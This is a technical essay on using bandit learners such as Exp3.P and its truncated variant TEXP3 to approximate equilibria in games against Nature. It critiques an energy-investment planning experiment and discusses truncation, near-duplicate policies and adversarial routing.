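One of their results suggests that the experiments did not use frequencies. In the modified version of the test problem, with ten rounds per policy, they report that all 59,049 policies lie above the truncation threshold at its lower settings in all 100 runs. A policy that was never drawn has frequency zero and can't lie above a positive threshold. Uniform draws would miss about three policies per run, and uneven draws would normally miss more. The output was therefore probably a list of probabilities, as in the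 pseudocode, though they may have been averaged.

The final probabilities may still have worked well in the original test problem, where a single policy did best in the longest runs. When the only equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies, the probabilities have no mixed equilibrium to circle, and Ito and colleagues proved that the last iterate of Tsallis-INF then converges in expectation. A planner cannot know beforehand that the game is of this kind, so anyone who implements the method from the printed pseudocode should add the counters and return $\hat p$ instead of $p_T$.

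## Cutting the mixture down to a few policies

The average strategy of a bandit run gives some weight to nearly every policy, including the bad ones. One cause is that Exp3.P picks a policy uniformly at random in a share $\gamma$ of rounds. For the planner's 59,049 policies and 100 million rounds, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's formula sets $\gamma$ at about 8.5%, so the learner tries every policy about 143 times regardless of its payoff. For 5.6 billion rounds, $\gamma$ is still 1.1%. The learner also keeps playing a bad policy until it has evidence against it.

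A mixture like this is hard to act on because a planner who draws from it may get a policy that no expert has examined, and 59,049 policies are too many to examine. In *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games*, Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2024) point out that, in general, mixtures over many actions are hard to interpret and carry out. The simplest remedy is truncation, which drops the rarely played policies and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1.

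### The TEXP3 rule

TEXP3, the truncated version of Exp3, sets its cut-off relative to the most frequently played policy. If $x_i$ is the frequency of policy $i$ after $T$ rounds, the rule keeps the policies with

$$x_i\;\ge\;\frac{\max_j\,(T x_j)^{\alpha}}{T},$$

where the exponent $\alpha$ is usually 0.7. Since $Tx_i$ is the number of times the learner played policy $i$, the rule compares each count with the highest count raised to the power $\alpha$. With 10,000 rounds and a top frequency of 0.4, the highest count is 4,000 and the cut-off is $4{,}000^{0.7}\approx332$ plays, or 3.3% of the rounds. The program applies the same rule to Nature's scenarios.

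Suppose a run of 10,000 rounds on the three-policy example plays A 4,900 times, B 4,800 times and C 300 times. The cut-off is 383, so C drops out and A and B get weights of 0.505 and 0.495. The guarantee rises from 0.494 to 0.497.

An exponent between 1/2 and 1 makes sense because good and bad policies accumulate plays at different rates. Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which policy $k$ falls short of the value of the game against Nature's equilibrium mixture. Against that mixture the average strategy earns $V-\sum_k\hat p_k\Delta_k$, and its guarantee cannot be higher than this, so

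$$\sum_k\hat p_k\,\Delta_k\;\le\;\text{expl}(\hat p).$$

In the three-policy example, C falls short by 0.1, so a strategy with an exploitability of 0.01 can put at most a tenth of its weight on C. Exploitability shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so the number of plays of an inferior policy grows at most like $\sqrt T$. The number of plays of an equilibrium policy grows like $T$, so a cut-off of order $T^{0.7}$ eventually separates the two groups if the equilibrium is unique.

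A weaker policy can take a very long time to drop out. If a policy in the planner's game falls short by 0.1 and the top frequency is 0.4, the proven bounds for Exp3.P do not guarantee that it drops out until about $6\times10^{25}$ rounds have passed. A real run may separate the policies far sooner, but no theorem guarantees this.

### Trials in card games

Truncation began as a trick for game-playing programs. *Upper Confidence Trees with Short Term Partial Information* (Teytaud and Flory, 2011) describes a program for Urban Rivals, an online card game in which players secretly choose the strength of an attack. The program searches a tree of possible continuations and runs Exp3 wherever both players choose at once. Teytaud and Flory reasoned that some simulations were pure exploration and that removing them before choosing a move might help. They kept only the moves whose simulation count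 was at least the highest count raised to the power 0.95, an exponent they describe as their "first random guess".

The pruned program played the unpruned one, and the results have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. In a separate test, with a margin of error of 3 points, the program played a copy of itself that used twice as many simulations.

| Simulations per move | Wins of the pruned program | Wins with twice the simulations |
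|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 52.2% | 55.6% |
| 200 | 56.7% | 54.8% |
| 400 | 56.3% | 59.4% |
| 800 | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| 1,600 | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| 3,200 | 54.6% | 55.7% |

Luck and guessing keep all win rates in this game close to 50%, so these gains are worthwhile. On average, pruning helped about as much as doubling the computing time, and it adds almost no computation.

Teytaud and Flory warn that their opponent tries to play the equilibrium and does not learn, so it cannot exploit a program that randomises too little. They saw no sign of this weakness in the games they looked at, but say it is difficult to test.

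In the three-policy example, such a test can hide a large loss in the guarantee. Against Nature's equilibrium mixture, the strategy with weights 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 earns 0.49, while A alone earns 0.50. The test would therefore favour dropping both B and C, although this would lower the guarantee from 0.49 to 0.2. An exponent of 0.95 can also remove policies with substantial weight. With 10,000 rounds and equilibrium weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the cut-off is about 4,290 plays, so the policy with weight 1/3 is dropped.

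Auger and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 on the Pokémon card game, where each player privately chooses a deck before play starts. The bandits chose only a two-card deck, and a simulator played out the rest of the game exactly. They used the exponent 0.7, budgets of up to 10,000 rounds and 100 independent runs for each point. The results, reported only as curves, show the truncated strategy beating plain Exp3 at all three settings of the exploration parameter. Against a uniformly random opponent, plain Exp3 was relatively weak at the setting that forces the most random play, while the truncated version did about as well there as at the other two. This supports the idea that truncation mainly removes forced exploration. But neither Exp3 nor a random player looks for weaknesses, so these tests, like the Urban Rivals match, don't show how the truncated strategy would do against an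 opponent that does. *Strategic Choices*, a comparison of bandit methods on board and card games, also reports a "very clear improvement" from TEXP3 in the two-player case.

Poker researchers have used a similar step. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, solve a simplified version of a large game and then set every probability below a fixed threshold to zero. Purification, the extreme form, keeps only the most probable action. A program using purification won one of the no-limit events in the 2010 computer poker competition.

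Ganzfried and colleagues also drew 1.5 million random games with four actions per side, solved each without its last row and column, and played the resulting strategy against the equilibrium of the full game. Purification helped in 17% of the games, hurt in 11% and made no difference in the rest. Part of its benefit in poker comes from correcting errors caused by simplifying the game, and a planner who samples the true matrix does not have those errors. They found that thresholding does not always raise exploitability, but proved that purification can do arbitrarily better or worse than leaving the strategy alone.

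### When truncation recovers the exact equilibrium

Auger and colleagues note that the 2011 paper gave no proof and no way of choosing the cut-off. They give a proof for a different procedure, which they call TBANDIT. They assume that all payoffs are 0 or 1 and that there is a unique equilibrium, in which each player's mixture uses $k$ actions, called its support.

When payoffs are 0 or 1, the nonzero equilibrium probabilities can't be arbitrarily small. They solve a system of $k$ linear equations with coefficients $-1$, 0 or 1, so they can be written as fractions with a common denominator of at most $k^{k/2}$. Every action in the equilibrium therefore has a probability of at least $1/k^{k/2}$. Auger and colleagues then show that if a strategy has exploitability $u$, each of its probabilities is within $2uk^k$ of the equilibrium value. This bound fails for general payoffs, where two strategies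 can perform almost equally well and still be completely different.

TBANDIT runs a bandit algorithm until its precision $u$ is below $1/(4k^{3k/2})$, so that every probability is within $1/(2k^{k/2})$ of its true value. It then removes the actions with probability below about $1/(2k^{k/2})$, which are exactly the ones the equilibrium doesn't use. A linear program solves the remaining small game, and its solution is the exact equilibrium of the full game. With $k=2$, the equilibrium probabilities are all 1/2, the required precision is 1/32 and the cut-off is 1/4.

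Auger and colleagues also analyse a version that rounds the probabilities to the nearest possible fractions. It needs no linear program but requires far more precision. With $k=4$, truncation tolerates errors of up to 1/32 in each probability, while rounding tolerates less than one in a million.

The running time of TBANDIT grows like $K\log K\cdot k^{3k}$, plus the time for the small linear program. The paper's conclusion gives the factor as $k^{4k}$ instead of $k^{3k}$, and later work quotes $k^{4k}$. The running time doesn't depend on a precision parameter because the answer is exact. Auger and colleagues say that the method needs $k$ below $\log K/\log\log K$, which is about 4.6 for the planner's 59,049 policies. The constants make the requirement stricter. If the planner's payoffs were all 0 or 1 and the equilibrium used two policies and two scenarios, the bound for Exp3.P would require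 57 billion rounds to reach a precision of 1/32, while the matrix has only 1.16 billion entries.

Liu and Teytaud call $\alpha=0.7$ theoretically guaranteed. The 2014 theorem does not support this, because it concerns a different cut-off, which depends on $k$, and relies on solving the reduced game afterwards. Auger and colleagues may have contributed to the confusion, since their conclusion calls the formal proof of TEXP3 new, but the TEXP3 in their experiments uses the exponent 0.7 and skips the exact solving step. The argument about growth rates shows that any exponent between 1/2 and 1, including 0.7, works in the limit.

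When the simulator is exact, the most restrictive assumptions can be avoided. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* gives a randomised method that finds every equilibrium of a game with $n$ actions per side, for arbitrary payoffs. It needs on the order of $nk^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of actions that appear in any equilibrium. The method uses a much larger matrix in which each row stands for a set of the original rows and each column for a set of the original columns. Each entry is the value of the original game restricted to those two sets, with tiny adjustments to break ties. The sets that make up the equilibria form a pure equilibrium of the larger matrix, which the method finds by reading only a few of its rows and columns. For $k=10$, the factor $k^5$ is 100,000, while $k^{3k}$ is $10^{30}$.

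### How short the list can be

All these results assume that the equilibrium mixes few actions, and whether it does depends on the game. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) shows that if the equilibrium is unique, both players mix the same number of actions, which cannot exceed the smaller dimension of the payoff matrix. A planner facing two scenarios would then mix at most two policies, but with 19,683 scenarios the limit rises to 19,683 policies, which is too high to be useful. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) cites a proof that in large games with random payoffs, an optimal strategy uses about half the actions on average. Payoffs in a planning problem follow from engineering and economics and are not random, so the equilibrium may well mix a smaller share of the actions, but this is not guaranteed.

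A planner who accepts a small loss can use a shorter list. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* proves that some list of slightly more than $\ln S/(2\varepsilon^2)$ policies, possibly with repeats, guarantees at least $V-\varepsilon$ when each entry is played with equal probability. The proof draws $m$ policies at random from the equilibrium mixture. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the list's average payoff in a given scenario is below $V-\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. If this chance multiplied by the number of scenarios $S$ is below 1, at least one list achieves $V-\varepsilon$ in every scenario.

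With 19,683 scenarios and a loss of 0.1, 495 policies are enough. A random draw of 530 policies achieves this loss with probability at least one half. The planner can draw them from the average strategy, but that strategy's exploitability then adds to the loss. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* shows that some games need this many policies, up to a constant factor, so five policies will be enough only if the game is favourable.

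### Sixty versions of one policy

Truncation keeps or drops each policy based on its own count, so it can fail badly when several policies are nearly the same. Suppose policy E earns 1 in scenario 1 and nothing in scenario 2, while policy F earns nothing in scenario 1 and 2/3 in scenario 2. The equilibrium mixture has probability 0.4 on E and 0.6 on F, and the value of the game is 0.4.

If we replace F with 60 versions that differ only in a minor detail, such as the site of a substation, the value of the game hardly changes. After 10,000 rounds the learner has played E about 4,000 times and the versions of F about 6,000 times. If it divides those 6,000 plays evenly, each version gets 100, which is below the cut-off of 332. All 60 versions therefore drop out, and the recommendation is E alone, which guarantees 0, the worst possible value. The mixture guaranteed 0.4 before truncation.

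Nineteen versions are enough to cause this failure, because each would then have 316 plays. An uneven division can also fail. If three versions of F have 400 plays each and the others fall below the cut-off, rescaling gives E a weight of 77%, and the guarantee is 0.15. A longer run helps, because the cut-off becomes a smaller share of the rounds. With an even division, all 60 versions reach the cut-off after about 550,000 rounds.

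Sixty identical versions would violate the assumption of a unique equilibrium. *Online Double Oracle* points out that a random change to the payoffs almost surely leaves only one equilibrium. But if the versions' payoffs differ by only a thousandth, no practical run would show which version the equilibrium uses.

The planner's list of policies is prone to this problem because each policy has at least ten neighbours that differ from it by one step in one investment. A neighbour is a near-duplicate if that investment matters little.

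Duplicates also slow down learning. Martin, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Nested bandits*, explain this with a puzzle from transport economics. A commuter who uses exponential weights to choose between a car and a bus becomes less likely to take the car when the bus company paints half its buses blue. Exp3 uses the same weights, so in the example it starts by playing E in one round out of 61 instead of one out of two.

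### Safer ways to shorten the list

The planner can merge near-duplicates before truncating. *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games* (Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) uses a result that bounds the loss. Suppose that for each dropped policy, some mixture of the remaining policies earns at most $\varepsilon$ less in every scenario. Then the planner loses at most $\varepsilon$ by dropping all of these policies at once, because the planner can replace each one in the equilibrium mixture with its substitute. If the 60 versions of F differ by at most 0.01 in either scenario, the planner can keep one of them and lose at most 0.01.

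The program can also merge similar policies after the run. It adds up their counts, removes the groups that miss the cut-off and gives each remaining group's weight to one representative. In the example, the versions of F have a joint count of 6,000, the cut-off is 441, and both groups remain, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

Martin and colleagues build the grouping into the learner, which first chooses a group of similar options and then an option within it. Their regret bound depends mainly on the effective number of options. If the 60 versions were identical, that number would be 2 instead of 61, and the bound would be about five times smaller than Exp3's. The method requires groups that are specified in advance and feedback that splits each loss into the part due to the group and the part due to the individual option.

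A simple safeguard is to limit the total weight that truncation removes, which TEXP3 does not do. If a mixture guarantees $g$ and the program removes a share $w$ of its weight, the rescaled mixture guarantees at least

$$\frac{g-w}{1-w},$$

because the removed policies contributed at most $w$ to the reward in any scenario. Removing the least played policies up to a total of 5% can therefore never cost more than about 0.053. In the example with 60 versions, this rule keeps E and 55 versions of F, a list that is too long but safe. Truncation by the TEXP3 rule removes 60% of the weight there, and the formula offers no protection. Drawing a list at random is also safe, because the versions enter in proportion to their joint weight. In this example, 185 draws from the untruncated mixture keep the guarantee above 0.3 with 95% probability.

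Once the list is short, the planner can compute the best weights with the linear program instead of keeping the rescaled frequencies. This last step of TBANDIT fixes the problem of three versions of F surviving with too little weight. It cannot restore a policy that truncation has removed, so merging has to come before truncation.

The small linear program should include all the scenarios, even though TBANDIT truncates both sides. Drabent and colleagues give a game that shows why. With rewards rounded for illustration, it is:

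| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Nature's only equilibrium strategy is scenario 3. If the program keeps only that scenario, all three policies earn 0.5 and the solver may return policy 3, which guarantees nothing. An equal mixture of policies 1 and 2 guarantees 0.5. The decision maker has several optimal strategies, so the uniqueness assumption of the 2014 theorem fails here too. Keeping all 19,683 scenarios is feasible for a short list of policies. With twenty policies, it takes 393,660 runs of an exact simulator.

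If the simulator is noisy, the program may also cut policies because of chance differences. For games with two scenarios, *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) gives a method that samples until a measured gap in the payoffs is large enough before identifying the policies in the equilibrium. If the budget runs out first, the method returns the equilibrium of the estimated matrix without cutting any policies.

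Choosing exactly $k$ policies is harder, because the best short list need not be part of the best longer one. In the three-policy example, the best single policy is C and the best pair is A and B. Afiouni and colleagues prove that the best lists for different lengths can have no policy in common, even when each contains at least two. Truncating an equilibrium, or adding policies one at a time, can therefore miss the best list. Afiouni and colleagues find it with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program with extra yes-or-no variables for which policies are on the list. In random games and in security games, small lists achieved more than 90% of the value of the game. The problem is NP-hard, so the exact search is better suited to a few hundred candidates left after a cautious truncation than to the original 59,049.

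However the list was produced, the planner can compare its guarantee with that of the untruncated average strategy to measure the loss from shortening. With a noisy simulator and a margin of 0.05, the polling method needs about 53 million runs for the short list, the same as for the full mixture. That is about 1% of what Exp3.P's bound requires for a precision of 0.1. Checking the short list this way would have exposed the failure with policy E at once.

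## The power-system investment experiment

Liu and Teytaud tested Exp3.P with truncation on an artificial energy-planning problem. By their own measures it works well, reducing 59,049 policies to two or three, with scores that improve as the budget grows. But the reward formula is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution indicates that the method chose the wrong policy.

### Design

The decision maker sets the levels of ten investments, and Nature sets those of nine uncertain developments, some of them technical breakthroughs and others disasters. An invented formula computes a reward from each pair of choices, and the program multiplies that reward by a random factor that can be as low as 2/3. The formula includes interactions between investments but, unlike a real planning model, does not simulate an electricity system hour by hour.

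In each run, two copies of Exp3.P play each other. The largest budget is 12.1 million rounds, or about 205 per policy. Liu and Teytaud average the results of 100 runs. After each run, the program truncates the output, using 0.7 as the main exponent.

The planner receives a short list of policies, a short list of critical scenarios, and a table of the reward for each policy in each scenario. The weights rank the entries in both lists. A committee can read a table of this size and debate whether a listed scenario is believable, which would be hard to do with 1.16 billion numbers. Liu and Teytaud present this output as one of the approach's main attractions.

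They score the recommendations by their mean reward against randomly drawn scenarios and by their reward in the worst scenario. The second score is closer to the equilibrium criterion.

### Results

With the exponent 0.7, about 37 policies survive truncation when the run has as many rounds as there are policies. At the largest budget the average is 2.6. The mean reward against random scenarios reaches about 6.86. The worst-case scores of the truncated mixture and of the single most played policy are:

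| Recommendation | 0.8 rounds per policy | About 205 rounds per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated mixture | −4.0 | 0.27 |
| Most played policy alone | −0.94 | 0.33 |

In the left-hand column, the learner has 47,239 rounds for 59,049 policies, so it never tries at least 11,810 of them. The large improvement from left to right shows that the learners pick up something useful long before they have seen much of the matrix, since even the largest budget is about 1% of the number of entries.

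However, the single policy has the better worst-case score in both columns, and Liu and Teytaud report the same at every budget they tried. This suggests that the game has a pure or nearly pure solution. If the equilibrium needed to mix several policies, as in the coin toss between A and B, dropping all but one should eventually worsen the worst-case score.

Liu and Teytaud also ran a modified version of the game, with a constant $c$ set to 1 and to 10. The captions of the two result tables are confusing, but the lower truncation exponents clearly remove no policies after ten rounds per policy. This happens when the learner's probabilities are still close to uniform. With an exponent of 0.5, for instance, a policy with an expected count of 4 is kept as long as the highest count is no more than 16. The method therefore produces a short list only after the learner has separated the policies,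 and ten trials per policy were too few for that in the modified game.

### The exact solution

With the noise averaged out, the game defined by the printed formula has a pure-strategy equilibrium with a value of 1.5. The decision maker invests fully in four of the ten options, including wind power, and puts nothing into fusion. Nature chooses the scenario without technical breakthroughs. No policy earns more than 1.5 in that scenario, and the four-option policy earns at least 1.5 in every other.

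Exp3.P appears to have most often played a different policy, which invests fully in the same four options and two more, one of which is fusion. This policy's scores match the reported mean of 6.87 and worst case of 0.333. Its average reward in its worst scenario is 0.5, and multiplying this by the lowest noise factor, 2/3, gives 0.333.

So the recommended policy guarantees 0.5 where 1.5 was possible. On the paper's scale, which includes unfavorable noise, the four-option policy would score $1.5\times2/3=1.0$, three times the best reported figure. A reader would not notice this from the published scores, because they rise steadily and the paper gives no exact solution to compare them with.

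The six-option policy has the highest average over all scenarios, so the run ended at the policy that the equal-probability criterion recommends. That criterion needs no opponent or equilibrium, and the argument for using a game started from the premise that nobody can justify equal probabilities. One of the two scores, the mean reward against random scenarios, measures success by this same criterion. A score of 6.87 is the best any policy can get on it, but it is not evidence for the equilibrium method.

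Nature's learner is probably the reason. The guarantee of the recommended strategy depends on Nature's regret, and Nature had to find the harmful scenarios among 19,683, with an average of about 615 rounds for each. During that search, the decision maker faced something close to random scenarios, and the policy with the best average collected most of the reward. Once Nature leaned towards the scenarios without breakthroughs, the decision maker had to unlearn its early preference, and the rewards of the two policies differ little relative to the full range of rewards. This explanation fits the numbers, but confirming it would require a longer run or a record of Nature's strategy over time.

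The pure equilibrium also means that the experiment could not have shown the equilibrium to be a better criterion than Wald's, even if it had succeeded. When a game has a pure equilibrium, the best guarantee of a single policy equals the value of the game. Wald's criterion for single policies therefore also selects a policy with value 1.5, and allowing mixtures adds nothing.

Both baselines were feasible to compute. The reward is a short formula, so most of the computation in an exact solution is evaluating it 1.16 billion times. The 100 runs at the largest budget, which produced one column of results, used about 1.21 billion evaluations. With that many, Liu and Teytaud could have filled in the noise-free matrix, found Wald's policy and seen that it solves the game.

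A planner with a slow simulator can't do that, but can still catch this kind of error. Running the recommended policy through all 19,683 scenarios takes about 0.16% of the largest budget, plus some repetitions to average out the noise. The worst scenario it finds can be added to Nature's short list, and the program can then look for a policy that does better in that scenario. Liu and Teytaud computed worst-case scores, but used them to evaluate the output rather than improve it.

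### What the theorem guarantees at these budgets

The Exp3.P bound gives no guarantee in this game for runs of fewer than about 56 million rounds, and even the largest budget is below that. At the smaller budgets, the theory's settings are also unusable, because Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's formula for the share of random play gives a value above 1 whenever the run has fewer than about 12 rounds per policy.

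The reported scores run from −4.0 to 6.87, so the range of rewards is at least 10.87, and the shortfall of 1.0 in the test game is at most 9.2% of it. To exclude a shortfall of that size, the theorem's bound requires at least 6.5 billion rounds, more than 500 times the largest budget. The learners might need far fewer in practice. The experiment shows only that 12 million rounds were not enough in a game with the simplest possible solution.

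### The cost compared with Wald and Savage

Liu and Teytaud say that the equilibrium takes less computation than the simpler criteria, and the idea behind the claim is sound. Randomising over policies dilutes isolated bad entries, so a method that needs only an approximate equilibrium does not have to find them. Suppose every policy but one has a single scenario in which it earns 0, and every other entry is 1. Applying Wald's criterion means finding the one policy without a zero, which can require reading nearly the whole matrix. For the equilibrium, if the zeros are spread evenly, with three policies failing in each scenario, the uniform mixture over all policies guarantees more than 0.9999 without a single query.

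But the comparison leaves out precision. Applying Wald's and Savage's criteria to the full matrix gives an exact answer, whereas the number of simulations the bandit method needs depends on the error the planner accepts. With an exact simulator, the number proven sufficient for Exp3.P is lower than the full matrix requires only if the accepted error is greater than about 0.22. The comparison is much more favourable to Exp3.P when the simulator is noisy.

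A search using Wald's criterion can also skip entries. Once a program has found a policy that guarantees 1.5, it can discard any other policy as soon as that other policy gets 1.5 or less in one scenario. In the test game, every other policy gets 1.5 or less in the scenario without breakthroughs. Checking the four-option policy in all scenarios and every other policy in that one takes 78,731 noise-free evaluations, less than 1% of the largest budget, and proves that the answer is exact. The search would take longer in practice because a planner doesn't know in advance which policy and scenario to start with. Experts who suspect that the worst case is a world without breakthroughs would have a good starting point.

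The refereed version of the work, *Efficient Decision Making under Uncertainty in a Power System Investment Problem* (2019), attributes the reduction in simulations to the sparsity of the equilibrium, which uses few policies. Truncation happens after the last simulation, so it can reduce the number needed only if the truncated strategy after a short run is as good as the untruncated strategy after a long one. The bound on Exp3.P's regret does not depend on how many policies the equilibrium uses.

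The test problem also shows a weakness of Exp3.P that doesn't depend on the choice of criterion. The algorithm treats the 59,049 policies as unrelated options, so a trial of full investment in wind provides no information about other policies that include wind. Yet the policies are combinations of only ten decisions, and a planner would mostly want to know about those ten. Adding an eleventh investment with three levels triples the number of policies to 177,147, although the planner has only one more decision to evaluate.

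### Objectives as extra scenarios

Energy planners usually care about more than cost. Liu and Teytaud propose listing each scenario once for every objective, which lets Nature choose which objective counts. With two objectives, the list doubles to 39,366. This adds only a modest number of simulations, since the Exp3.P bound rises by about a third and one simulator run can often return both scores.

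The difficulty is the common scale. Take a single scenario and two policies, one based on gas and one on wind, with invented scores between 0 and 1 where higher is better:

| Policy | Cost score | Emissions score |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Wind | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The equilibrium plays gas with probability 0.4 and guarantees 0.66 on both objectives. Now suppose the planner doubles the worst conceivable emissions, which set the bottom of the emissions scale. The two policies are unchanged, but their emissions scores become 0.65 and 0.95. The equilibrium then plays gas with probability 0.64, so this seemingly technical choice moves the recommendation from mostly wind to mostly gas.

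Nature's strategy in this game is a set of weights on the objectives. The weight on cost is 0.6 on the original scale and 0.43 on the new one. Planners normally choose such weights and have to defend them, whereas here the algorithm returns the weights least favourable to the decision maker. This may appeal to a committee that cannot agree on weights, but its members would have to agree on the scales instead, which have as much influence and are harder to discuss.

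A second problem is easy to miss when objectives are treated as scenarios. Only one scenario will come true, and a coin toss protects the planner because the scenario does not depend on how the coin lands. But every objective applies to whatever the country builds, so if the coin selects gas, the emissions score is certain to be 0.3. The guarantee of 0.66 applies to each objective's expected score, and the planner tosses the coin only once. A planner who wants the finished system to do tolerably well on every objective should compare the lowest score in each row, 0.3 for gas and 0.5 for wind, and choose wind.

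The planner can treat the objectives like the supplier who reacts to what the country builds, by replacing the reward in each true scenario with the lowest score across the objectives. This keeps the number of columns at 19,683, but the objectives still need a common scale. If the planner has a carbon price, it is simpler to convert the emissions to money and add them to the cost, which makes the trade-off between the two explicit.

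Other planners have done the opposite and treated scenarios as objectives. A review published by NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, frames planning under uncertainty as a decision with multiple criteria, one for each scenario. The planner looks for the option closest to an ideal that is best in every scenario. The choice depends on how the planner measures distance. Counting only the largest shortfall gives Savage's rule, and adding up the shortfalls gives the same choice as giving the scenarios equal probabilities. This version avoids the problem of scale as long as every scenario is scored in the same unit, such as pounds.

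### Planning studies since 2016

Before this experiment, Jialin Liu's 2015 thesis, *Portfolio Methods in Uncertain Contexts*, compared several bandit algorithms on a power-system problem. The 2019 conference paper again tests the method on an artificial investment problem. No independent planning study appears to have adopted the method or tried it on a real system. The closest later use in the power sector is in *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory* (2020), where two Exp3 learners play each other, one defending a grid and the other representing a deliberate attacker.

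According to NESO's review, British grid planning uses least-worst regret, which is Savage's criterion for single options, and the system operators it surveyed do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. The conditions that Liu and Teytaud describe are therefore common in practice, but planners handle them with a simpler rule and a short list of options.

Research has mostly focused on modelling uncertainty better. *Coping with Uncertainties in the Electricity Sector* (Weber, Heidari and Bucksteeg, 2026) reviews stochastic optimisation, which needs probabilities, and robust optimisation, which protects against the worst case within a specified set. It also reviews information-gap decision theory, which measures how wrong a forecast can be before a plan fails, and modelling to generate alternatives, which generates very different plans that are almost as good as the best one. Like truncation,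 this last method gives planners a short list to discuss, but it does not model an opponent.

*Tractable Probabilistic Models for Investment Planning* (2025) builds probability models into a mixed-integer optimisation. This suits uncertainties with plenty of data, but helps less with the future of fusion. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Power System Planning via Gradient Descent*, model day-ahead decisions, real-time corrections, storage and limits on how fast power plants can change their output. Their algorithm adjusts the investments step by step, using sampled operating conditions to choose the direction. It exploits the relation between neighbouring plans, which Exp3.P ignores. A model of this kind could supply the reward for each policy and scenario, while the game handles the uncertainties that have no probabilities.

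Real planners can also revise their plans later, which the policies in the test problem do not allow. *Flexible planning of low carbon power systems under deep uncertainty*, a study connected with the Australian system, finds that stochastic planning has a lower expected total cost than deterministic approaches and also costs less in the worst-performing scenarios. A game against Nature could include flexibility by listing plans that specify how to respond to new information, but the number of plans grows quickly. If planners will receive one of two pieces of information in ten years and can then set one further investment to any of three levels, each of the 59,049 initial policies expands into nine plans, for a total of 531,441.

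*The second French nuclear bet* is an example of a planning study with a detailed model. It uses robust decision making, which looks for strategies that perform well across many possible futures. It examines 27 strategies for refurbishing France's ageing reactors under all combinations of the uncertain parameters, in nearly 8,000 runs of an investment and dispatch model. The robust strategies close 10 to 20 reactors early and extend the life of the rest, as a hedge against higher refurbishment costs, low demand and low carbon prices.

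With 27 strategies, 8,000 runs correspond to slightly fewer than 300 scenarios. For a game of that size, the Exp3.P bound guarantees a precision of 0.1 only after about 11 million simulations, more than a thousand times as many as computing the whole table takes. The linear program would solve the finished table almost instantly. Researchers could therefore use existing tables like this one to start testing whether mixing strategies would improve the guarantee in a real planning problem, without a bandit algorithm.

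## Other uses, and who the second player is

In the investment problem, the columns of the matrix stood for developments that nobody chooses. The regret proof doesn't depend on this, so two low-regret learners will still approximate the equilibrium if the columns are a real attacker's moves or the data for training a model. But people use the resulting mixture differently in each case. A defender who faces an attacker repeatedly should make a new draw from it each time. A planner who faces one unknown world uses it as a hedge. Someone who trains a model usually averages the mixture into a single model instead of drawing from it.

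### Attackers who adapt

Alice and Bob can build a secret key from pairs of entangled particles sent through intermediate stations called repeaters. Tampering weakens the correlation between the particles, so they can detect eavesdropping with a statistical test on their measurements. *When Routes Run Out* (Bell, Mendoza Estrada and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of route as a game between Alice and an eavesdropper, Eve. The rows are the routes through the network, and the columns are the places Eve can attack, either by intercepting particles on one link or by degrading the memory of one repeater. In each round, 350 simulated pairs travel along Alice's route. Alice earns 1 if the measurements pass the test, and Eve earns 1 if her attack lies on the route. Both sides run Exp3 for 500,000 rounds on each of 50 networks.

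The solution depends almost entirely on the network's structure. If four routes share no link or repeater, Alice does best to use each a quarter of the time. Eve then attacks the route Alice chose with probability 1/4, and Alice keeps three quarters of the success rate she would have without an attack. If every route passes through one repeater, Eve attacks that repeater every time and Alice keeps nothing. Across the 50 networks, the share Alice kept during the last 25,000 rounds had a 0.99 correlation with the exact minimax solution.

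A player can earn the value of the game with an exploitable strategy, so the duality gap of the average strategies is a better test than whether the player earns that value. The median gap fell from 0.026 after 100,000 rounds to 0.013 after 500,000, close to the 0.012 that a $1/\sqrt T$ rate predicts. The games were small, with about 14 routes and 30 attacks on average, so a linear program could solve them directly. The experiment tests whether the learners find the right answer, but it doesn't show that they are needed for games of this size.

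The reference solution is itself inexact, because each entry of its matrix is the average of 16 yes-or-no trials. An entry with a true value of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.1. The payoffs also don't always sum to the same constant, because in about a fifth of the rounds without an attack the test fails and both players earn nothing.

Suppose two separate routes pass the test 90% and 60% of the time when Eve is elsewhere. If Eve tried to minimise Alice's success, Alice would use the better route with probability 0.4 and guarantee herself a success probability of 0.36. But Eve's program counts only hits, and in the equilibrium of that game Alice uses both routes equally often, which guarantees her only 0.30. Bell and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the limited length of the runs, and the gap does grow with the size of the game. But a mismatch between the payoffs could leave a gap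 that longer runs would not remove.

Alice can actually play this mixture because she can choose a new route for every batch of pairs. As in the game against Nature, her guarantee holds only if Eve cannot see which route she has drawn for the current batch.

In the three-policy example, suppose the decision maker plays 100 rounds against an opponent who chooses the scenario each time. If the decision maker tosses a new coin between A and B in every round, the average reward is almost certain to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the opponent does. If the decision maker tosses the coin once and keeps the result, the opponent soon notices and holds the reward to 0.2 or 0.1 from then on. The defender therefore has to redraw before the attacker can discover the last draw and react to it.

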